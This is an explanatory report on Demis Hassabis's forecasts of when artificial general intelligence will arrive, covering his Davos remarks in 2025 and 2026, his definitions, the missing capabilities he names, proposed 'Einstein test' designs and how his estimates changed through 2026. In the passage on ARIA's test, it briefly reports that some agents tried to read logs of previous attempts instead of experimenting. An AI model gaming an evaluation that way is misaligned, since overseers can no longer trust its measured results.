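# Demis Hassabis at Davos, 2025 and 2026: His AGI Timelines and Calls for International Coordination

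## What Hassabis forecast at Davos in 2025 and 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory, in 2010. The laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and builds the Gemini models. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, according to *Fireside Chat* (2026), an event notice from the Indian Institute of Science. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when Alphabet announced that he would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) from the news agency ANI.

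At the World Economic Forum's meetings in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2025 and January 2026, interviewers asked Hassabis when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. His 2025 answer was vaguer than the press reported. In 2026 he said five to ten years, and stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade.

### What he counts as AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI in a live podcast recording at Davos in January 2026, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed the "all", meaning the rarest human abilities as well as the common ones. In mathematics, the system would have to both solve hard problems and come up with the important conjectures. In physics, it would have to be able to come up with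 something like general relativity, and in art it would have to be able to found a new genre, whereas today's models imitate existing ones.

He then included physical abilities in his definition of AGI. People can play sports and control their movements with great precision, and he said robotics was still "way off" that. On the Forum's own stage that week, he also counted working robots and "physical AI" as part of AGI.

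This is a stricter definition than some others in the field use. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the World Economic Forum's expert council on AGI, described the council's working definition in a podcast that the Forum published with the 2026 session. It requires human-like performance on cognitive tasks "in a range of digital settings". A system that could not pick up a cup might meet that definition but would not meet Hassabis's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI was poorly defined, and that he wished everyone could agree it had already gone by and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

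Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would already deserve the name superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein and Feynman produced new theories with ordinary human brains, which makes the ability rare but still human. He reserves "superintelligence" for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply holds for each ability on its own, but nobody has had the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete at once, so a machine that met his whole definition would be broader than any person who has ever lived. Because his definition is so demanding, his dates are less cautious than they sound next to those of people who would declare AGI sooner.

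At Davos in 2025, Hassabis said that human intelligence was the yardstick because it is the only known example of general intelligence, and he spoke of simulating all human cognitive abilities. He did not state the physical requirement, and nothing he said that year shows that his dates took robots into account. He also said that a system did not seem to need to act in the world to acquire intelligence. That remark concerns how a machine learns, so it does not contradict his later view of what a machine must be able to do.

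### January 2025: "Folding Science"

Hassabis made his 2025 remarks on timing in a half-hour session called "Folding Science" on the morning of Tuesday 21 January. He shared the stage with Ardem Patapoutian, a neuroscientist at Scripps Research who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in medicine, and Alison Snyder moderated. *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief* (Ranger, 2025) calls the session a panel and other coverage calls it a fireside chat, but they refer to the same event. *Folding Science* (dig.watch, 2025) has a full transcript.

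Most of the half-hour session was about biology, and headlines focused on Hassabis's hope of seeing AI-designed drugs in clinical trials that year. AGI came up in the last four minutes. Snyder said that some technology leaders were now predicting AGI sooner than they had before, and that some had changed their dates within the previous eight weeks. She asked whether Hassabis had changed his mind, since he had said that many breakthroughs were still necessary.

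Hassabis said that people overrated AI in the near term and underrated it in the medium to long term. He expected it to be revolutionary "in the sort of five, 10-year timescale". He said current systems perhaps lacked one or two big breakthroughs, which would "take more of a five-year timescale", but allowed that none might be needed and that scaling up existing methods might be enough. He suggested that people who expected AGI that year or the next had "slight ulterior motives", such as raising money.

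PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) reported that Hassabis "believes AGI could come in five to 10 years", although he does not say so in this answer. The paraphrase is understandable, since Snyder had asked about AGI and he replied with those numbers. But he used "five, 10" for AI's effect on the world, which could be revolutionary without AGI, and "five" for the missing research. Taken strictly, his words put AGI no earlier than about 2030 if the breakthroughs are necessary, and they set no latest date.

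The transcript is rough. It gives the Go champion Lee Sedol's name as "Lisa Doll", and it seems to omit a negative from the sentence about the five-to-ten-year timescale. As printed, that sentence means that people already understand how transformative AI will be, although Hassabis had just called it under-appreciated. Errors like these could obscure a word or two, but probably not a whole statement about when AGI will come.

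Hassabis gave two better-known estimates outside Davos in the same weeks. He told Big Technology that AGI was "probably three to five years away" in an interview held in London and published on 23 January 2025. He gave the 50% estimate in Paris that February. In a third interview, *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* (Albergotti, 2025), published at the end of the Davos week, he said only that truly general models were "still a little bit away".

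### January 2026: "The Day After AGI"

On 20 January 2026, the subject had its own session at Davos, "The Day After AGI", which paired Hassabis with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. She had interviewed the two men together in Paris the year before and opened by reading their predictions back to them.

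Amodei had predicted a model that could match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he thought this would not turn out to be far off. Minton Beddoes then reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by it. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he said, and explained which kinds of work he thought would be harder to automate.

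So she supplied the figure in this exchange, and Hassabis agreed to it loosely. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, wrote that Hassabis himself "said that there was a 50% chance" of AGI "within the decade". This is a fair summary of his position but would be wrong as a quotation. "Within the decade" could also be read as "within ten years", which is a much later date.

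Hassabis brought up the other figure unprompted. When Minton Beddoes asked whether governments grasped the scale of what was coming, he said that too few economists were working on it and that there was not much time, even on his own timelines "of like five to 10 years away". A few minutes later, Amodei said he wished they had five to ten years, but his own guess was one to two.

The Forum warns that its transcript comes from speech-recognition software and may contain errors. A second transcript, dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), matches it on the 50% question and the reply. The best check on "five to 10 years" is that Amodei repeated the figure to Hassabis on stage.

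Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. A model could do Nobel-level work in many fields without being able to do physical work. But Amodei also spoke of AI "better than humans at everything" in perhaps one to two years, or a little longer, so a stricter definition cannot explain the whole gap, and the two also disagree about the speed of progress.

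### The other interviews of that week

Hassabis talked to several journalists around the 2026 meeting. The podcast he recorded with Kantrowitz is the most useful of these conversations for dating his forecast, because he listed everything AGI must do, including physical skill, before saying "I think we're five to ten years away from that". In the Forum session, he gave the range without specifying what AGI must do.

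The same interview contains the most widely repeated phrase, that today's systems are "nowhere near". Kahn reported it as a verdict on AGI as a whole, but Hassabis was referring to the invention of a new physical theory or a new genre of art, which he had just described. Kahn's version still follows from what Hassabis said, because Hassabis makes such invention a condition of AGI. The phrase does not show that he thought current systems were far behind people at everything, and he told the Forum audience that week that he could see self-improving AI working in coding and mathematics.

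He also spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a written summary of the conversation, he kept to a 50% probability of AGI by 2030 and again defined AGI as having all human cognitive capabilities. If the summary is accurate, this is better evidence for the 50% figure than his nod to Minton Beddoes, but the summary does not quote his words on the date.

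Alex Heath interviewed Hassabis before a live audience for the newsletter Sources. In *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, Heath described him as more conservative about the rate of progress than some of his peers. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026), which appears to cover the same interview, reports his estimate of five to ten years for a system that can create new science and work in the physical world.

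The podcast notes to The Economic Times' *Demis Hassabis on China, Apple and AGI* give the same range, five to ten years, for machines doing original science. Hassabis counts this as only one of several requirements for AGI, so the forecast is compatible with AGI arriving later.

In a Semafor interview before he travelled to Davos, Hassabis said there was not "a lot of time" to settle various questions before AGI, but he gave no number (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). A longer figure, "10, 15 years' time", comes from a podcast that Fortune (2026) wrote up in February. It refers to the "new golden era of discovery" he expects AI to bring about, not to the arrival of AGI.

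### What a 50% date means, and what a range means

A 50% date, or median, is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. The other half of the probability is for later dates, and may include dates decades away and the chance that the event never happens. So a 50% date of 2030 for AGI would not be proved wrong just because AGI arrived in 2028 or had still not arrived in 2033.

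"The end of the decade" could mean 31 December 2029, when most people consider the 2020s to end, or 31 December 2030, when the decade ends on a strict count from the year 1. The Bloomberg version, "by 2030", is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. On the day of the 2026 session, the earlier date was just under four years away and the later one just under five.

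A range such as "five to ten years" does not include a probability. Hassabis could mean that he is nearly certain AGI will arrive within that range, or only that he thinks it is the most likely period, and he has not said which. The years the range covers also depend on when he says it, whereas "the end of the decade" is a fixed date.

| What the estimate was for | Wording | Said in | Calendar reading |
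|---|---|---|---|
| AI's transformative effect | "five, 10-year timescale" | January 2025 | 2030 to 2035 |
| The missing breakthroughs | "more of a five-year timescale" | January 2025 | about 2030 |
| All human cognitive capabilities | 50% by the end of the decade (the moderator's words, which he accepted) | January 2026 | end of 2029 or of 2030 |
| AGI | "five to 10 years away" | January 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |

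Hassabis's two estimates from January 2026 are hard to reconcile. His range began five years from that month, in January 2031, but on either reading of "decade" he also gave AGI an even chance of arriving before then. If the range held most of his probability, spread evenly, his 50% date would fall around the middle of 2033.

Hassabis was more likely speaking in round numbers than estimating two different things. The 50% question mentioned only cognitive capabilities, while the range he gave Kantrowitz also covered robotics, which could add some years. But on the Forum's stage he used both figures for "AGI" within half an hour without making that distinction. Both statements fit a forecast of about even odds by 2030, with most of the remaining probability in the first half of the 2030s. However, few listeners would take "five to ten years away" to include a 50% chance of less than five.

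## The reasons behind the forecast

At Davos in 2026, Hassabis stood by the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and explained why. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he found it easiest to imagine automating engineering, coding and mathematics, "partly because they're verifiable". He expected natural science to take longer, because a chemist may have to make a compound, or a physicist run an experiment, to find out whether the AI was right.

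Checking matters because developers train a model by having it attempt a problem many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model towards the ones that scored well. A computer can run a program against its tests in seconds, and proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof about as quickly, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. A chemist who has to synthesise each compound cannot supply scores nearly as fast. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is only a partial exception, since it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

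He then said that coming up with a question, theory or hypothesis is harder than solving existing problems, and called it the highest level of scientific creativity. Stellar Moments quotes him telling Bloomberg that finding the right question is "often way harder than finding the answer". He did not say why on stage, but the point about checking suggests a reason. Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but nothing comparable can confirm that a conjecture is worth proving, and mathematicians may need decades to find out.

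He concluded that there "may be one or two missing ingredients". Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes him guessing in December 2025 at one or two breakthroughs on the level of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-leading Go player in 2016. He expected AGI to need these on top of scaling, meaning more computing power and data for existing methods.

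This argument supports an order of events better than a date. It implies that AI will master checkable work first, then experimental science, and finally the invention of new theories. But nobody can predict when such a large breakthrough will come, and the same reasons would fit a forecast of three years or fifteen.

### The missing ingredients

Hassabis names more than two missing capabilities, which is compatible with "one or two" breakthroughs if one breakthrough supplies several of them.

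Continual learning is the one he discussed longest with Kantrowitz at Davos. A language model stops learning when its training ends. It can look up a fact on the web, but this does not change the model, so it has to look the fact up again the next time. Google's Personal Intelligence feature gives the model a user's own data, which Hassabis called "baby steps" because he wants experience to change the model itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own play, but only in board games, and he did not know whether such methods would work in the messier real world. He also wants better memory, which would keep what is important and discard the rest, as he says the brain does.

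A world model is a system that can predict how the physical world behaves. Hassabis gave the example of Veo, Google's video generator, which can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a scene in which liquids and objects move realistically, though he admitted that the physics was not fully accurate. A robot with a good world model could simulate many ways of completing a task before it moved.

World models would also help with long-term planning. He said that people will spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten, while current systems can plan only over short periods.

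Consistency was on his list a year earlier, in the London interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. He said that models were very strong at some things and "surprisingly weak" at others. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he made the point more sharply in February 2026, saying that impressive systems still sometimes failed at simple mathematics. By then, models had reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

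The last ingredient is the ability to form original hypotheses. In 2025 he pointed out that AI could play Go at world-champion level, and asked whether it could have invented Go. At Davos in 2026 he applied the same standard to the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had begun to solve some of them, and he welcomed the solutions but thought they were far from true invention.

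One of his own researchers made the theoretical case a week later. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (drawing out what follows from premises), but have no mechanism for abduction (inventing a new explanation). As The Decoder explains, he accepts that models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. His claim covers only explanations for which no template exists in language, so the missing ingredient is narrower than "hypotheses" suggests. Pushmeet Kohli, also of Google DeepMind, is more optimistic and describes a transition to AI agents that "actively generate novel hypotheses" (Kohli, 2026).

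### The Einstein test

Hassabis has turned this last ingredient into a test. In January 2025 he asked whether a system could come up with relativity, given the information Einstein had. In India in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI.

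程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports a different version, which sets the cutoff at 1901 and asks for Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, his theory of space and time without gravity. The two versions are not equally demanding, because a system with the 1911 cutoff would start with some of Einstein's key ideas. By then he had already published special relativity, the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, so a test with the later cutoff might not measure the ability Hassabis is interested in.

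Either version is hard to run, and the first problem is a shortage of text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published between 1700 and 1913, whereas modern models train on trillions. Scientific papers made up 0.13% of the collection, though many of the books also covered science. Einstein published his 1905 papers in German, and an English collection leaves out much of the physics he read. The model, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 43% on a multiple-choice test of easy school science, where guessing would score about 25%. A smaller modern model scored 77%. Some of that gap may come from the modern wording and content of the questions.

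Later knowledge also leaks into models trained on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a model trained only on text from before 1931, yet Luo and colleagues note that it can correctly name the US president in 1936. Scanned books contain modern notes and catalogue entries, and the examples used to teach a model to answer questions usually come from living people or modern models. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1905 doesn't solve the problem, because its training data already includes what happened next. Modern models also don't imitate the period reliably. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found that none of the models they tested represented the years from 1831 to 1930 fully persuasively.

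Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what to ask the system. A tester who gives it the experiments that puzzled physicists around 1900 has already picked out the evidence that mattered. The answers would also be difficult to grade. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein dropped the ether in special relativity, but Lorentz's mature theory makes the same predictions, so examiners would have to judge the explanation as well as the equations.

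Michael Hla has tried a small version of this test. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* puts his model at 3.3 billion parameters and its training text at about 22 billion tokens. Mentat's *The Einstein test* reports flashes of physics but no genuine derivation. This is weak evidence for Hassabis's view, because a model that small, trained on so little text, would probably fail whether or not language models can invent theories.

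Two other designs avoid the need for a historical model. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, although a model may still recognise them. The UK research agency ARIA (2026) asks agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds, which no training text describes. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. ARIA's design comes closer to testing discovery, but it tells the agent what to look for, and Hassabis thinks deciding what to look for is the harder part.

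### The self-improvement loop

AI might find the missing ingredients for the laboratories through a self-improvement loop, in which AI systems do the research and coding that produce better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. The loop closes when it no longer needs a human. (The Forum's podcast introduction defines "closing the loop" as an agent acting and adapting to the results, but Hassabis and Amodei were talking about AI that builds AI.) At the end of the session, Hassabis said that world models and continual learning would need to be solved if self-improvement did not "deliver the goods on its own".

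Hassabis expected the loop to work in coding and mathematics, but he said it was "an unknown" whether it would fully close, partly because he counts robotics as part of AGI. A coding agent can rerun a failed program immediately, but a robot takes time to move and, if it breaks, to be repaired. He also mentioned messy domains where answers are slow to verify. He called some of them "NP-hard", a loose use of the term, since many NP-hard problems are hard to solve but have answers that are quick to check.

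Finally, he said that closing the loop in some domains might require AGI itself. If so, researchers could not rely on the loop to reach AGI in those domains and would need another method.

Amodei relied far more on the loop, and his guess of one to two years depended on it. He said that some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote, and that models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He accepted that AI could not speed up everything, and named chip manufacturing and training time as limits, but he found it hard to see the process taking longer than a few years.

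Amodei thought his disagreement with Hassabis came down to how soon AI could do the coding needed to build better AI, but that explains only part of it. Hassabis expected this coding loop to work. His remaining question was how far engineering and mathematics can go towards solving the natural sciences. Two people could agree that AI will soon do all AI programming and still disagree about whether it will then produce a working robot or a new theory of physics within a year. Amodei's best argument is that AI research is itself mostly code, so automated researchers might invent continual learning sooner than people would. Hassabis's best argument is that some experiments are slow and better code does not speed them up.

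### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was more sceptical than either of them. Kahn reports that LeCun, speaking elsewhere in Davos that week, said language models had succeeded "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He argued that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to plan, and that training on text alone will never give it that ability.

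Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AGI probably needs world models, but they disagree about the role of language models and the other large "foundation models" trained on broad data. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure these would be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the only one. Each man was defending his own organisation's approach. DeepMind trains Gemini on images and video as well as text, and plans to merge these abilities into one model. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, also trains models on video, but aims for them to predict objects and concepts rather than individual pixels.

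### What has happened since

Events since January 2026 strongly support the first step of Hassabis's argument. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, although writing code is only part of the engineering job Amodei described. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

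People had posed every problem on the list, so these results do not test whether AI can pose good questions. They do make it harder to separate solving from inventing. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of efficient computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Inventing such a construction is a creative step, even when the problem is old.

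Experimental science has moved more slowly, as he expected. His own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, released a technical report in February 2026 claiming more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of how proteins bind other molecules, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Yet in October the company was still planning to start its first human trial by the end of the year, a year later than Hassabis had hoped at Davos in 2025. Even with better predictions, a trial still required months of laboratory and regulatory work beforehand.

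In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that his estimate of four years or less reflected a growing belief that the industry had found the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*). He pointed to AI agents as evidence, which he could "see really happening now". He described the current stage as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but do not yet improve AI on their own.

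His list of what AI still lacked hardly changed. A Chinese write-up of one of his interviews, 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), published that June, says that the next hurdle is learning to ask questions and that agents still need lasting memory. In October, when he shortened his estimate again, he still said that AGI would differ from current models in its consistency and original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He seems to have still considered these abilities necessary for AGI but expected them sooner.

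## How his dates moved before and after Davos

Hassabis publicly estimated when AGI would arrive both before and after the two Davos meetings, most recently in October 2026. For most of that time he pointed to about 2030, though his wording varied so much that he sometimes seemed to be moving the date later. In October he gave an earlier date, 2028 or 2029.

### The estimates in order

By later accounts, DeepMind's founders thought in 2010 that AGI would take roughly 20 years, which also gives 2030. Those recollections are weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time, and Hassabis remembers having doubts. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), he recalled that DeepMind's first game-playing system went months without winning a point at Pong, and that he wondered then whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early.

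In May 2023 Hassabis told a Wall Street Journal conference that very general systems could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025 he gave Kantrowitz a narrower range of three to five years. In Paris that February he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, which draws on a CNBC story, reports that by March he expected the first forms of AGI in five to ten years. In two months his earliest date had moved from 2028 to 2030 and his latest from 2030 to 2035. The phrase "first forms" cannot explain the later dates, since early versions of AGI should arrive before complete ones.

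Hassabis repeated the range that spring in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). "Maybe we're five to 10 years out," he said, adding that some people expected AGI sooner and that this would not surprise him. He said the timeline was "like a probability distribution". In San Francisco in December 2025, he gave Axios the same range and called AGI "quite close".

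His estimates shortened after Davos. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In May he told Axios it could come in four years or sooner. He still broadly expected it around 2030, but now considered 2029 possible.

澎湃新闻 dates the Stanford conversation to June and gives Hassabis's estimate there as three to five years. Stanford published the conversation on 18 June, but it took place in May, since the host mentions a speech Hassabis gave "earlier this week" at Google's developer conference, which was held that month. In the transcript, Hassabis puts AGI at "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The transcription software evidently split the year 2030 in two, so he meant 2029 to 2031.

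That summer Hassabis was vaguer. In his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In August, when he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, he called it "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* takes that range from a Semafor interview from about the same time, but it is a second-hand summary.

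The October estimate comes from a Wall Street Journal profile. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, quotes him: "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the same range. Both articles paraphrase the range, and they rely on the same interview, so neither confirms the other.

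| Date | Occasion | Wording | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding, by later accounts | roughly a 20-year project | about 2030 |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | about 2026 to 2033 |
| January 2025 | Interview in London | "three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| February 2025 | Paris, on stage with Amodei | 50% by the end of the decade | end of 2029 or of 2030 |
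| March 2025 | DeepMind's London office | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Spring 2025 | TIME interview | "five to 10 years out" | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | "5 to 10 years away" | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | "five to 10 years away" | 2031 to 2036 |
| January 2026 | Davos | stood by the 50% estimate | end of 2029 or of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Interview | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 |
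| May 2026 | Axios interview | four years or sooner | by spring 2030 |
| May 2026 (published in June) | Stanford | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | His own essay | "only a few short years away" | no dates given |
| August 2026 | Statement on his new role | "close at hand" | no dates given |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

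At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was still saying AGI was five to ten years away, though he had said three to five a year earlier. Press accounts of the October change usually describe a steady shortening instead. 程, for example, gives his estimates as five to ten years, then three to five at the start of 2026, and then two to three. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, and that some report a longer range from the AI summit in India in February 2026.

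### Sliding, then shortening

Hassabis said AGI was "five to ten" years away in March 2025 and again in January 2026. Taken literally, his predicted window moved ten months later over that period. By contrast, someone who firmly expects AGI in 2030 should say "five years" in 2025 and "four years" in 2026.

His two interviews with Kantrowitz differ even more. In January 2025, Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. A year later, at Davos, he said five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036, so the two ranges don't overlap. He included robotics in the later interview, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

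The 50% date did not slide. He gave it in Paris, stood by it at Davos, and was still naming 2030 in May 2026.

Hassabis's timeline shortened between January and October 2026 by more than rounding can explain. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, and in October, two to three. If his view had not changed, the October estimate would have been a little over four to a little over nine years. The start of the range moved two years and three months earlier, and the end moved six years and three months earlier, from January 2036 to October 2029. The range also narrowed from five years to one.

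How much he changed his mind depends on whether his October range is compared with his January range or with the 50% date he gave that month. The middle of the October range is April 2029, more than four years earlier than the middle of the January range, July 2033. But it is only 8 to 20 months earlier than the 50% date, depending on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030. The smaller shift is probably more accurate, because he had given the 50% date as a probability and repeated it for over a year, while "five to ten years" was a looser phrase.

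His estimates therefore only partly converged on 2030. They stayed near that year for a long time and were closest to it in May 2026, when he named it to both Axios and Stanford, but the October range ends before 2030.

### A stable view, an update or a message

Until May 2026, Hassabis's statements fit a stable but loosely worded view that AGI had about even odds of arriving by 2030. He may have said "three to five years" when thinking about the earlier possibilities and "five to ten" when thinking about the later ones. His remark to Perrigo suggests he thinks this way.

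This does not work for October, because someone who still puts half the probability after 2030 would not name a single year before 2030. Hassabis himself also called the change an update.

Before he gave the new estimate, he had said at Stanford that several things he had expected to come later were already happening, and AI agents had become useful in people's work that year. It is less clear what changed between May and October. 澎湃新闻 attributes the new estimate partly to progress at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, but doesn't quote him to support this. Hunt calls it an open question which technical advance persuaded him. By then, AI had solved a series of famous mathematical problems. That would be a reasonable ground for updating his estimate even under his definition, but it would not prove that the missing ingredients were two years away.

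Alternatively, he may fit his dates to his audience or his company's interests. He has suspected others of this, at Davos and elsewhere. He told Perrigo that people had watered down the definition of AGI, partly to raise money, and at Stanford he said some of his peers were "way too certain".

The timing of his own forecasts gives little support to the idea that Google's commercial interests shaped them. In December 2025, Google's Gemini models had advanced so far that OpenAI declared a "code red". A short forecast would have added to the excitement, but he said AGI was five to ten years away. He gave his shortest estimate after he had handed over the daily running of the laboratory. He still has a stake in enthusiasm about AI, as Alphabet's chief scientist and as the head of a company that was raising billions of dollars.

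There is better evidence that he chooses his words to create urgency. At the end of Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity". Four months earlier, during Davos week, he had apparently dismissed such talk. Stellar Moments' summary of his Bloomberg interview, the only source for the remark, quotes his reply to Elon Musk as "the singularity? very premature".

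If he did say it, the two statements can both be true. "Foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, and he told the Stanford audience that there was much more work to do. "Singularity" also has more than one meaning. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, Benjamin Larsen defined it as the point at which AI systems can improve themselves faster than people can understand or control. Hassabis said at Stanford that he meant the new era that would begin around the arrival of AGI, a looser definition that does not require runaway self-improvement.

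Still, he had gone from playing the word down to closing a conference with it. He told Axios that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare. He used the phrase again in his July essay, which called for a new body to test frontier models. His admission concerns only his choice of words. The dates he gave Axios and Stanford that month are consistent with each other and with the 50% estimate from Paris. But wanting governments to act quickly gives him a reason to mention the earlier end of his range, and this could have made the October figure sound firmer than his private view.

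### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

The Decoder quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as calling AGI predictions "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A more specific objection is that Hassabis did not explain why several long-standing problems would all be solved at about the same time. In January 2025 he listed for Kantrowitz the capabilities AI still lacked and then said that AGI was three to five years away, although researchers had worked on several of these problems for decades.

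According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the number of breakthroughs AGI needs might be as high as "a small handful, less than five". As a rough illustration, if each breakthrough had an 80% chance of arriving within five years, independently of the others, the chance of having AGI by then would be 80% if it needs one, 64% if it needs two, and about 41% if it needs four. So someone who is unsure whether the number is one or four should not be confident about a narrow range of dates.

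The best reply is that the breakthroughs are not independent. One method might supply both memory and continual learning, and AI systems that are good at research could speed up the search for all of them. Either development would raise the odds of achieving all the breakthroughs, but Hassabis still couldn't use it to work out which year to expect AGI.

Other laboratory leaders give similar dates, but Kanchwala points out that agreement on a number does not make it right, especially when definitions differ. In spring 2025, when Perrigo brought up the timelines of Altman and Amodei, Hassabis interrupted, "Ultra-short, right?" Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis's October window begins about three months before that. Since he requires more of AGI than most of his peers do, his forecast is now among the bolder ones.

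### The drug trials

The deadline for one of Hassabis's Davos forecasts has already passed. On 21 January 2025 he said that Isomorphic Labs would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs "in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan." Bloomberg Law reported the remark the same day in *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). In July, Isomorphic's president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that human trials were close.

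No trials began that year. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that Isomorphic had not yet taken a drug into clinical trials, while a competitor, Insilico, had candidates in trials in China. At Davos that month, Hassabis gave a new date, the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described this as a delay.

According to Quartz (2026), he gave Bloomberg another explanation in May, saying that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which the company had since begun. Pre-clinical studies test a drug in cells and animals before clinical trials test it in people. A missed target seems the likelier explanation, though leaving out "pre-" is an easy slip. Murdoch was talking about human trials six months after the 2025 remark, and the press had reported the plan as clinical trials from the start.

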